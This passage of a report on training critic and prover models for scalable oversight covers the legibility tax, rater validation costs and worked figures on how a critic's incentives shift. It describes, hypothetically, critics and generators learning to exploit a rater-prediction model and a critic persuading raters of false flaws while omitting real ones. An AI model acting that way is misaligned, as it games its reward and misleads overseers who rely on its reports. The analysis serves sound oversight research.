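A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems than one trained to write checkable solutions, but its solutions were hard for people to follow. The checkable prover still solved more than the starting model. The researchers call the difference in accuracy between the two trained provers a legibility tax.

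Giving up some accuracy for legibility may be worthwhile if undetected errors do serious harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that one generator is right 90% of the time and raters catch 30% of its errors, while a more legible one is right 80% of the time and raters catch 80% of its errors. The first leaves undetected errors in 7% of outputs and the second in 4%. But a developer can measure this trade-off, or use this method to train for legibility, only on tasks with known answers.

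### When the rater is the validator

For much of the work that critics should help with, such as research plans and long summaries, there is no Wikipedia page or reference program to settle whether a criticism is true, so a rater has to validate it.

RLAC's smaller number of checks would be most valuable here. If each check took a person five minutes, the 76,800 checks in the biography experiment would take 6,400 hours, compared with about 36,600 hours for checking every fact. One person working full time would still need more than three years to do the checks for training a small model to write short biographies. A developer could train a model to predict the raters' verdicts and use it for most of the checks, but the critic and the generator could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes as well.

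The critic's objective also changes to finding the criticism that the rater is most likely to accept, rather than the criterion that the output is most likely to fail. When an output is sound, the critic can win only by persuading the rater of something false.

Suppose raters accept 80% of true criticisms and 10% of false ones. The critic makes a true criticism of every flawed output and a false one of every sound output. If 40% of outputs are flawed, raters accept a true criticism of 32% of outputs and a false one of 6%, so about 16% of accepted criticisms are false. Once training has cut flawed outputs to 5%, those figures become 4% and 9.5%, so about 70% of accepted criticisms are false. The generator then learns mainly from raters' mistakes, even though raters are as careful as before.

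A fixed acceptance rate of 10% is also optimistic, because training rewards the critic for finding false claims that people tend to believe. Finding such claims would be easier with raters who defer to a confident critic, as in the experiments on over-reliance.

Letting the critic report that it found no flaw would help if rejected criticisms were penalized. The critic would then do best to make a criticism only when the chance that raters accept it exceeds $k/(1+k)$, the threshold from the discussion of incomplete lists. With a penalty of $k = 0.25$, the threshold is 20%, so the critic would make the true criticisms in the example and leave out the false ones. But because the threshold depends on what raters accept rather than what is true, the critic would leave out an obscure security hole that only 15% of raters can confirm and report an imaginary flaw that 30% find convincing.
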